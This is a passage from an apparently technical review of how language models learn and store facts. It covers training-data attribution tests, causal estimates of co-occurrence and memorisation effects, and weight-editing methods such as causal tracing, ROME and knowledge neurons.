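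Next they fine-tuned new models without some of the extracts. In one condition they removed the 500 extracts with the highest TRAK scores for each fact. In another they removed the 500 best matches from BM25, a standard keyword search. In the last they removed every extract annotated as stating one of the facts. The accuracies are averages over eight models.

| Extracts removed | Number removed | Accuracy on the 50 facts |
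|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Highest TRAK scores | 17,914 | 66% |
| Best keyword matches | 18,146 | 90% |
| All those annotated as stating a fact | 10,780 | 88% |

The models still knew 88 per cent of the facts after the researchers had removed every annotated statement of them. Removing the extracts TRAK selected had a larger effect. TRAK selected more extracts than were annotated, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the keyword search removed slightly more extracts than TRAK and had less effect.

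The 100 per cent in the table is guaranteed, because Park and colleagues chose facts that the fine-tuned model got right. A fresh run on unchanged data might well score lower. In Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments, such reruns correctly answered only 78 to 90 per cent of the questions previously answered correctly. Much of the drop to 88 or 90 per cent could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, in which case removing the direct statements did even less than it seems. The drop to 66 per cent is harder to explain by such variation.

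Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, repeated this test and got a much smaller effect from standard TRAK. Accuracy fell by 8 per cent at the largest removal they tried, compared with 34 per cent in the original. Differences in implementation presumably explain the gap, so one can conclude little from a method's name alone.

Yu and colleagues then changed the loss from which they computed the gradients. With the usual loss, $-\ln p$, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\ln[p/(1-p)]$. The two gradients point the same way, but

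$$\nabla(-\ln p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\ln \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the new one.

With the new loss, removing the documents TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 40 per cent instead of 8. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Both changes together increased the drop from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 per cent for a plain product of gradients. The new score no longer follows from the derivation of influence functions, because the model was trained on the usual loss. The new score may work better because the documents had large gradients earlier in training, when the model was still learning from them.

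### Stating a fact and teaching it

The retrieval test reverses the ranking of the methods. In Park and colleagues' experiment, BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding extracts that stated the fact. They measured this by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the highest-ranked correct extract comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced TrackStar, found the same conflict in a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search with BM25 was significantly better than gradient methods at finding text that states a fact. On the tail-patch test, however, the text TrackStar chose scored 0.90 per cent, compared with 0.41 per cent for BM25's choices and 0.52 per cent for sentences known to state the fact.

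The tail-patch test favours gradient methods. TrackStar selects text whose gradient resembles that of the fact, and the test then takes a training step along the gradients of that text. This step should raise the probability of the answer more than a step on text chosen for the words it shares with the fact.

*DATE-LM* avoids this problem by retraining. On a version of FTRACE-TREX with 285 facts, BM25 placed 78 per cent of the supporting examples in its top 50 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. LESS, a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning data, placed only 17 per cent in its top 50. But removing LESS's top ten examples and retraining left the model with lower accuracy than doing the same with BM25's. The model got 37 per cent of the facts right without LESS's choices and 49 per cent without BM25's. Removing LESS's choices also led to lower accuracy in two Llama models, with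 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

A document can teach a model a fact without stating it. The model may combine two statements, as in Park and colleagues' example of one text that says the largest pyramid is in Giza and another that says Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn from a sentence about Bulgarians how a country's name becomes the name of its people, and apply that pattern to Koreans. Or the text may make one answer more likely in general. A model that has read a lot about France will tend to answer "France" when asked where a town is, and will often be right.

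Conversely, a document can state a fact without helping the model learn it. The model may already have learned the fact, or many other documents may state it too. The wording may also not help with the probe, as when Grosse and colleagues' sentences put Zorald Pfaff's name before the office. Annotation errors probably explain some of the mismatch too, though Park and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it.

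Retrieval is the right test for someone who wants a source to cite, but it is a poor way to find out why the model gives an answer. A keyword search doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents even if the model had never learned the fact.

### False facts and invented ones

DATE-LM's own test tries to make keyword search less useful by corrupting the data. The developers chose 20 answers, such as Italy, and replaced each with a wrong one, such as Canada, in half of the training examples where it was correct. They then looked for questions that the fine-tuned model answered with the planted error. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

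| Method | Share of relevant examples in its top 50 | Planted errors remaining after removing its top ten per swap and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31% | 27% |
| Similarity of the model's internal signals | 63% | 20% |
| Product of gradients | 23% | 33% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 63% | 1% |
| LESS | 49% | 23% |

Two of the methods were equally good at retrieval, but removing the examples chosen by one left 20 per cent of the errors, while removing those chosen by the other left 1 per cent. Methods with the same retrieval score can therefore choose examples that have very different effects on the model. Cosine similarity of gradients had a smaller advantage over the two simpler methods in the 1-billion-parameter models, where removing the examples it chose left 10 and 13 per cent of the errors.

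All the errors in the second column were present before retraining, again because the developers selected questions that already showed the error. Removing ten random examples per swap would show how much of the fall was due to chance. The test also concerns something broader than a single fact. A model that has read that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada may learn to say Canada where Italy would be right, and so say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The benchmark counts the cheese example as a source of that error.

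Yu and colleagues used invented facts so that the model could not have learned the answers in earlier training. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They could vary how many documents taught each fact while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when each function had only one, but when each had 50, fewer than 10 per cent of them were among its top 50 results. EK-FAC fell less, from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. No gradient method got above 32 per cent on the sorting rules. BM25 did well throughout because it could easily match the invented names and distinctive words.

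Part of the decline is expected, since a correct leave-one-out estimate is small when 50 documents teach the same thing. But Yu and colleagues also found that averaging over the whole document dilutes the evidence for a fact, which is in only a few tokens. Using log-odds and only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Nautiyal's gradients also worked better on the tokens that spelled out the made-up word.

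### Real facts in small pretrained models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to showing how a model learns a real fact during pretraining. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact it had learned, they deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object. They also deleted sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name was very common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

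The first model gave the right answer for 20.5 per cent of 3,221 facts that the text supported, or about 660. The second got 261 of these wrong and about 400 right, despite the deletion. Its overall accuracy was only 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 103 facts, so it must have got roughly 158 facts right that the first model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting sentences about Warsaw removed it as a rival answer for the capital of the Czech Republic, so the second model answered Prague.

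Chance is another likely reason, because the two models read their data in different orders and there was only one pair. If chance caused most of the 158 gains, it probably caused a similar number of losses. Many of the 261 facts may then not have depended on the deleted sentences, and no attribution method could be expected to trace those facts to them.

For the lost facts, Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the ten sentences with the highest influence scores from the first model named both subject and object. At most 26 per cent did. In a similar experiment on a collection of openly licensed text, which yielded only 52 lost facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. The methods did much better on one grammatical construction, as in "There are few cars", where the figure reached 86 per cent.

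For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences from K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, named only the subject or only the object. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences count as misses, but some probably helped the model learn the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues could stop models from learning facts only by also replacing documents that named just the subject or just the object, and Sindlinger and colleagues had themselves deleted many such sentences. So although the 26 per cent shows that the methods seldom find direct statements, it may understate how often they find text that mattered.

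### Where the estimates hold up

The best results come from small models, fine-tuning, and groups of examples. *Small edits, large models* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 236 documents, scored them with MAGIC, and checked the scores by leaving out five subsets. The predicted and actual rankings agreed perfectly in all ten runs. This is strong evidence, although a single match would be weak because five subsets have only 120 possible orders. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution software paper, tested MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC against 400 retrained copies of a fine-tuned GPT-2 and obtained LDS values comparable to those in the original papers.

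Estimating the effect of removing a group of documents can be difficult, even in small models. Matlin and colleagues report that, in a 160-million-parameter model that other researchers had pretrained on a billion tokens, removing the tenth of the documents that EK-FAC ranked as contributing most to toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. The document scores combined toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Yu and colleagues found the same dilution with facts. Suppressing small clusters of high-scoring tokens, rather than removing whole documents, cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

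For large models, checking the scores is now a bigger obstacle than computing them. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. LoRIF used the tail-patch test for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters because retraining them repeatedly wasn't feasible, and it scored only fine-tuning data. It leaves validation at the scale of real pretraining to future work. When a large model has learned a fact from thousands of web pages, there is still no good evidence that the scores predict what would happen if it were trained without those pages.

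None of the five tests checks which parameters hold the fact. Each uses a single score per document, and the earlier example with two weights showed that the entire score can be assigned to either weight. Both assignments would do equally well on every test, so a method could predict retraining perfectly and still be wrong about where the model stores the fact.

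## Causal estimates from many facts and a model's answers

Elazar and colleagues estimated how a property of the training data, such as how often two names appear in the same sentence, affects a model's answers across many facts. Attribution methods instead look for the training documents that led to a single output. The estimate requires only the training text and the finished model's answers, without a second training run or gradients.

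One trained model can serve as many small experiments because its training text covers facts so unevenly. Some pairs of names appear together in thousands of sentences and others in only one or two. Some facts appear in the exact words of a test prompt, while others appear only in different words. Researchers can then compare facts as they would patients in a medical study, with those that have the property of interest as the treated group and the rest as controls.

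However, nobody assigned the facts to these groups at random. A famous fact is more likely to appear in any given wording, and the model is more likely to have learned it from other sentences. Fame is therefore a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Kandpal and colleagues ran their retraining experiment after finding a correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when ten training documents named both the subject and the answer, and over 55 per cent when ten thousand did. Questions about obscure things might be harder, which could also produce this correlation. To check this, they looked at human accuracy on another set of questions and found that it was highest where the documents were fewest.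 But those people had the relevant text in front of them, so they didn't have to recall the answer.

### Adjusting for a confounder

This example uses invented numbers. A subject and object are a treated pair if the training text states their fact in the exact words of the prompt, and a frequent pair if their names often appear in the same sentence.

| | Treated pairs | Share answered correctly | Control pairs | Share answered correctly |
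|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 160 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Rare | 40 | 0.4 | 450 | 0.2 |
| All | 200 | 0.72 | 500 | 0.25 |

The raw gap is 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47. Much of it arises because 80 per cent of the treated pairs are frequent, compared with 10 per cent of the controls, and the model does better on frequent pairs with or without the exact wording. Comparing like with like gives a difference of 0.1 for frequent pairs and 0.2 for rare ones. Frequent pairs make up 210 of the 700, or 30 per cent, so the adjusted effect is

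$$0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.17.$$

This is an example of the backdoor formula. If $X$ is the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the confounders,

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\,P(Z = z).$$

The notation $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to $x$, rather than observing that it has that value. The average treatment effect is the average outcome under $do(X = 1)$ minus the average outcome under $do(X = 0)$.

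Matching also compares like with like: for each treated pair, the researcher picks the control that resembles it most closely. In the example, the matched sample has the same mix as the treated pairs, so the estimate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. This is the average effect over the treated pairs, while 0.17 is the average over all the pairs, and both are correct. With 160 frequent treated pairs and only 50 frequent controls, the researcher would have to use some controls several times.

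### The causal graph and three hypotheses

Which variables belong in $Z$ depends on what causes what. Elazar and colleagues set out their assumptions in a causal graph, where an arrow stands for a direct influence and a missing arrow for the assumption that there is none. In outline, the graph has these links:

- Whether a fact is true affects how often its subject and object share a sentence.
- The fact, that count and the available phrasings determine which sentences appear in the training text.
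- The training text shapes the model.
- The model and the prompt together produce the answer.

A phrasing affects both the training text and the prompt. A common phrasing is more likely to appear in the text and may also be easier for the model to complete, which can make exact repetition look more useful than it is. The set $Z$ must block the path through phrasing and every other path from the treatment to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, and it must not include anything the treatment affects.

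They tested three shortcuts a model might use to complete a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of". It might repeat the object of a training sentence that matched the prompt word for word (exact match). It could also predict the object that most often occurs with the phrasing, whatever the subject (pattern–object co-occurrence), or the object that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the relation (subject–object co-occurrence).

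| Shortcut | Treated case | Matched control | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The training text contains the full sentence | The same fact in a phrasing that the text lacks | Phrasing, truth of the fact, and how often the names share a sentence |
| Pattern–object | The object is the one most often found with the phrasing | The next most frequent object, with the same subject and phrasing | Whether the text contains the full sentence |
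| Subject–object | The object is the subject's most frequent companion | The next most frequent companion, with the same subject and phrasing | How often the names share a sentence, in five bands |

Testing the subject–object shortcut takes extra care because the object that appears most often with a subject is often also the right answer. If a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", it may be using a stored fact or just giving the country that appeared most often with Paris in its training data. So Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 prompts, covering 35 relations, that change the relation but keep the type of answer. In one example, the prompt became "Paris is not the capital of" and the answer was still "France". In another, the answer to "Safari is a product of" was "Apple", but the answer to "Safari was sold to" was "Boeing", which is wrong but shows that the prompt's wording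 affected the answer.

### Effects in BERT and its relatives

The table gives the average effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 versions of BERT-base with different seeds, mean | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
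| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

An object's chance of being named by BERT-base rose by 18.54 percentage points when it was the object that appeared most often with the subject. Elazar and colleagues take this to mean that 18.54 per cent of the model's predictions are based on the most frequent pairing. Their interpretation goes beyond the evidence, because an average difference between two groups can't show how the model arrived at any particular answer.

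Across the 25 versions with different seeds, the subject–object effect had a standard deviation of only 0.58 points, so that result doesn't depend on one lucky run. The pattern–object effect is less stable. BERT-base's 12.42 is nearly three standard deviations above the mean of the 25 versions, so its lead over BERT-large may have little to do with size. In RoBERTa, the two co-occurrence effects roughly swapped. Elazar and colleagues suggest this is because RoBERTa, unlike the other models, wasn't trained on a task involving pairs of sentences.

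They also ran the analysis on answers that couldn't reflect the training text. For an imaginary model that always gives the right answer, the estimated effect of exact match was 1.62 points, when it should be zero, so part of BERT-base's 2.95 could be an artefact. Models with random weights gave estimates between −3.52 and 3.58 for pattern–object co-occurrence, which casts doubt on the smallest ALBERT result. For subject–object co-occurrence, the estimates from all these controls were within half a point of zero, so the effect of about 18 points is much more reliable.

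The altered prompts have a weakness too, because a model trained to predict missing words could answer "France" even if it takes the word "not" into account. People seldom write that Paris is not the capital of somewhere, and when they do, the next word may well be "France".

BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa date from around 2019 and fill in missing words instead of writing text. Studies of newer models have mostly reported correlations. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often the training text mentions a thing from how often it uses a particular name for it. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on factual questions rose with both, but more strongly with mentions of the thing itself. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency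 explained 60 per cent of the variation among 16 of them. Frequency still predicts what newer models know, but neither study's result rules out confounders.

### Memorisation and the order of the data

Facts also differ in when they appear in training, and this order is usually random. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this random order to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's predictions of that passage. The method requires only the data order and the checkpoints that the developers saved. It measures memorisation in one particular model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' measure averages over hundreds of models.

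The simplest estimate compares passages the model has trained on with passages held out of training. That works if both are random samples from the same source, but developers may have removed duplicates from only one of them, or chosen harder passages for testing. Lesci and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares changes over time:

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

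Here $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log probability, at checkpoint $c$, of the passages the model read at step $g$. Checkpoint $g-1$ is the last one before the model read them, and $\infty$ marks the held-out passages.

Suppose the group's average rises from −6,000 to −5,900 nats per passage, while the held-out average rises from −6,200 to −6,140. The model has improved by 100 nats on the group and 60 on the held-out passages, so the estimated effect of training on the group is 40 nats. Comparing only the final values would give 240 nats, but 200 of those were already there before the model was trained on the group.

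The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without training on the group, its average would have changed by as much as the held-out average did. The two averages may start at different levels. If the group consisted of chess games and the model was later trained on many other chess games, the model would improve more on the group than on the held-out passages even without training on the group, and the estimate would be too high. Pythia's developers shuffled the data, so large differences of this kind are unlikely. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect beforehand, which is safe here because a batch can't change earlier weights.

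Lesci and colleagues applied the method to eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, they treated all the passages a model trained on between two checkpoints as one group. They scored 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in the first pass through the data.

- **At the next checkpoint.** Every group showed some memorisation. The effect was larger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate.
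- **Later in training.** Larger models memorised more and retained more, while the smallest retained nothing detectable. The effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after exposure.
- **At the end of the first pass.** Many groups no longer showed a detectable effect, and the groups read last showed the most.

They think the learning rate explains this pattern. Large updates early in training store a passage strongly but also overwrite earlier passages, while the small updates near the end do less of both. The forgetting is consistent with the *Hubble* experiments, in which Wei and colleagues chose when to insert the text. But finding no detectable effect is weak evidence of complete forgetting, since only about 100 passages represent each group of roughly a million.

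*Pythia* (2023) had instead concluded that the order of training data has little impact on memorisation, because memorised passages were scattered through training much as chance would predict. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two results differ because the studies used different measures and statistics. They also point out that a common measure of memorisation, whether a model can complete a passage word for word, assumes that the model couldn't have done so without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a short, predictable one.

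This method would be hard to use for a well-known fact. Pythia trains on about 2.1 billion tokens between checkpoints, so the capital of France probably appears in every stretch, and no stretch can serve as the period before exposure. The method also subtracts anything that improves predictions on the held-out passages equally, including general knowledge, so it largely measures the model's memory of particular texts.

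### Where these estimates can go wrong

Unobserved confounders are the main threat to these estimates, especially for Elazar and colleagues, who call the assumption that there are none "strong and untestable". A fact that appears in the exact words of a prompt probably also appears in more paraphrases than other facts do, and counting the sentences that mention both entities captures this only partly. They also group these counts into wide bands. The top band includes every count above 1,000, so it puts Paris and France together with Paris and Germany, although the first pair appears together in about ten times as many sentences.

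We can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain the adjusted effect. In the simplest case, the bias is the confounder's effect on success multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the two groups. In the invented example, suppose an unrecorded property raised success by 0.34 and was 50 percentage points more common among treated pairs than among controls of the same frequency. The bias would be $0.34 \times 0.5 = 0.17$, which is the whole adjusted effect. Elazar and colleagues left this kind of sensitivity analysis to later work.

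The risk is much smaller when something close to chance decides which items get the treatment. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found such a case in a model's token vocabulary. The usual algorithms rank candidate tokens and keep those above an arbitrary cutoff, so strings just above and just below it should be similar. In models with 850 million parameters, having its own token made a string about 2.7 times as probable. A similar comparison might work for documents, because filters often keep web pages that score above a threshold. However, a fact on a page just below the threshold may also appear on many pages above it.

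All these methods also need access to the training data. RoBERTa's original data weren't public, so Elazar and colleagues had to train their own version. For simple counts, an open collection may be an adequate substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five collections, and the rankings from any two correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. An open collection doesn't help with exact wording or the order of the data, which vary from one training run to another.

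Even a perfect estimate of an average effect is weak evidence about any one fact. An average of 18.54 points could mean that the treatment produced the answer in 18.54 per cent of cases and changed nothing else, or that it produced the answer in 30 per cent and prevented it in 11.46 per cent. In the 25 BERT models, the average subject–object effect also differed greatly between relations, at 57.64 points for capitals and 1.93 for places of birth. Lesci and colleagues likewise make causal claims only about groups of passages, because estimating the effect for a single passage would require much stronger assumptions.

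### Co-occurrence in experiments that change the data

Experiments that alter the training text support the general claim that co-occurrence matters, but also show its limits. Nadkarni and colleagues found that OLMo 2 models still learned many facts after the recent documents naming both subject and object were removed. The size of that effect can't be compared directly with the 18.54 points for BERT, because deleting a document removes plain statements of the fact along with the co-occurrence, while Elazar and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of co-occurrence, partly by using prompts for which relying on co-occurrence gives the wrong answer.

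*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a closer test. It uses 50 pairs of fictional people and varies how often the text links each person to an institution, while keeping the number of sentences per person the same. In each version, training continues from the same checkpoint. The relative frequency of the links affected which person the model later preferred as an answer, even though the prompt contained the facts needed to choose correctly.

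Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, varied how often entities appear in the training text. They trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever name appeared more often in the training text, in this case France. This tendency was much weaker when the researchers selected natural text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. They caution that selecting text this way also changes its topics, so frequency may not be the only cause.

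The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed the same tendency early in training. At the first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lesser item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Reversing the question thus serves much the same purpose as altering the prompts for BERT. Chan and colleagues say they can't establish that frequency was the cause in the large models, because they didn't change those models' data. By the end of training, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had learned to compare some of the quantities correctly, so a shortcut that dominates early needn't explain the finished model's answers.

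### Behaviour without a location

None of these designs can locate a fact in the weights. They use only the training text, the prompts and the model's outputs, so two models that give the same answers get the same estimates wherever they store the facts. For example, the 25 BERT models had nearly identical subject–object effects, although the same parameter may have different functions in models with different seeds.

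*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models store co-occurrence statistics in different layers from true factual associations, and that only the factual associations are much use for reasoning. If so, the BERT results may concern different parameters from those that hold a fact the model can reason with. A researcher can't test this from the models' answers alone, and has to change the weights in particular layers and see which answers change.

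## Changing the weights of the finished model

Researchers test which weights a model relies on to recall a fact by removing some of them, overwriting them, or returning them to earlier values, and then checking which answers change. This takes far less computation than retraining. But the result depends on what replaces the original weights, and changing weights can alter an answer even when the model stores the fact elsewhere.

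### Tracing a fact through the model

The best-known work of this kind started with the model's internal signals and moved on to the weights later. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. At every layer the model holds one vector, called a hidden state, for each token of the prompt. The layer's attention and feed-forward parts each add something to it. Causal tracing measures which hidden states carry a fact from the prompt to the answer. It needs three runs of the model:

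1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves all the hidden states and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the hidden state from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

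The indirect effect of that hidden state is

$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

For a similar prompt, Hase and colleagues report a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of what was lost to the noise.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes its name, and that attention later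 copies the result to where the model uses it.

They also repeated the restoration while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so its usual effect must pass through those outputs. Holding attention fixed instead made much less difference.

All this is good evidence about the route a fact takes through the network, but it's less direct evidence about the weights, because a hidden state in layer 15 depends on the weights of every layer below it. Restoring a state also tests whether that state is enough to bring back the answer, not whether the model needs it. And the average hides a lot of variation between facts. When Hase and colleagues traced individual facts in GPT-J, the effect for many of them peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers that editing methods usually change.

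### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test their account, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first produces a list of numbers, the activations of the layer's neurons, and the second, $W$, turns them into the layer's output. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table, in which the activations $k$ are the key and the output $v = Wk$ is the value. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

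1. Put "Space Needle" after 50 short random pieces of text, and average the activations at its last token. This average is the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

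The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other subjects use.

For a small example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{so} \quad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

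The new matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 2)$, as intended, and doesn't change the output for the unrelated key $(0, 1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with $k_*$, used to produce $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now produces $(0, 2)$. An edit to one subject can therefore affect other subjects with similar keys.

On a test with 10,000 records, GPT-2 XL gave the required answer 22.2 per cent of the time before a ROME edit and 99.8 per cent after. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 99.6 per cent, so ROME's high score is weak evidence for the lookup-table account.

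ROME also locates facts very coarsely. Its formula generally changes every entry in $W$, which is about ten million weights in one layer of GPT-2 XL, and the researcher chooses the layer beforehand.

### What the editing results refute

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for the idea that middle feed-forward layers store facts. The comparison by Hase and colleagues, described in the first section, undermines that argument. Edit success depended almost entirely on the choice of layer, and the tracing result on its own explained only 1.6 per cent of the variance in edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were very slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

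In these results, ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer presumably had a large effect mostly because ROME failed at the last one. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success, so ROME's high scores can't fully explain these statistics.

They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one variant, the edit had to make the model give the true answer when the subject's name was noisy, which is what restoring a hidden state does in tracing. Tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose one.

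Successfully editing a fact at one layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so one layer can outweigh another. For example, if layer 5 adds 3 units in favour of "Seattle", an editor can make layer 9 add 5 in favour of "Paris". The model will then answer "Paris", even though the old association in layer 5 is still intact.

The results don't undermine tracing as a measure of where information about a fact passes through the model, and they don't show that the model spreads each fact evenly over its layers. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. If they were right, edits should succeed in many layers, and success in one of them can't show where training stored the original fact.

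### Neurons and training examples

Knowledge neurons, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022, are a more precise kind of location. The method gives each feed-forward neuron a score for one prompt. It raises the neuron's activation in $m$ equal steps from zero to its usual value $\bar w$, and adds up how quickly the probability $P$ of the answer rises along the way:

$$\frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\big)}{\partial w}.$$

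With enough steps, the score is the probability with the neuron working normally minus the probability with it switched off. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.8 normally and 0.5 without the neuron, the score is 0.3. When either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, both therefore score zero, which is the same problem that leaving out one document has.

Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, used these scores to test whether the training examples that influenced an answer can be used to find the neurons that produce it. They fine-tuned three models, with 125 to 560 million parameters, to classify claims and answer multiple-choice questions. For each test item, they listed the neurons most important for the item itself, then made a second list from the top neuron for each of the most influential training examples. Then they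 switched off 100 neurons from each list. The table gives the share of fact-checking predictions that changed.

| Neurons switched off | OPT, 125 million | Pythia, 410 million | BLOOM, 560 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important for the test item | 32.2% | 0.2% | 31.2% |
| Most important for its influential training examples | 1.4% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In two of the models, the neurons that mattered for the influential examples were mostly different from those that mattered for the prediction. In Pythia, neither set of neurons mattered. Yu and colleagues also worked in the other direction, looking for training examples that relied on the same neurons as the test item. The top tenth of examples ranked this way shared less than 20 per cent of its members with the top tenth ranked by influence functions, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

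The method may partly explain the gap. To save computation, Yu and colleagues calculated influence from the final classification layer alone, but the neurons are in the layers below it. The models also needed surprisingly few feed-forward neurons. With all but one switched off, 88 per cent of OPT's fact-checking predictions stayed the same, and it hardly mattered which neuron remained. Yu and colleagues attribute this to attention. Choosing among a few labels is also much easier than producing a name, so switching off neurons might do far more damage to a model that has to recall facts.

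### Searching for a removable group

Scoring neurons one at a time misses combinations, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Elhelo and colleagues searched for them with a learned mask, a list with a one or a zero for every feed-forward neuron and attention head. A zero switches the component off, which has the same effect as setting its weights to zero. Gradient descent can't adjust a list of ones and zeros directly, so the program works with numbers in between and rounds them whenever it runs the model. The loss it minimises favours a group with these properties:

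- Without the group, the model does no better than chance on one fact in one question format.
- When placeholder letters replace the subject in the prompt, copying in the group's activations from the normal prompt brings back the answer.
- Neither change affects other facts in that format, or the same fact in other formats.
- The group is small.

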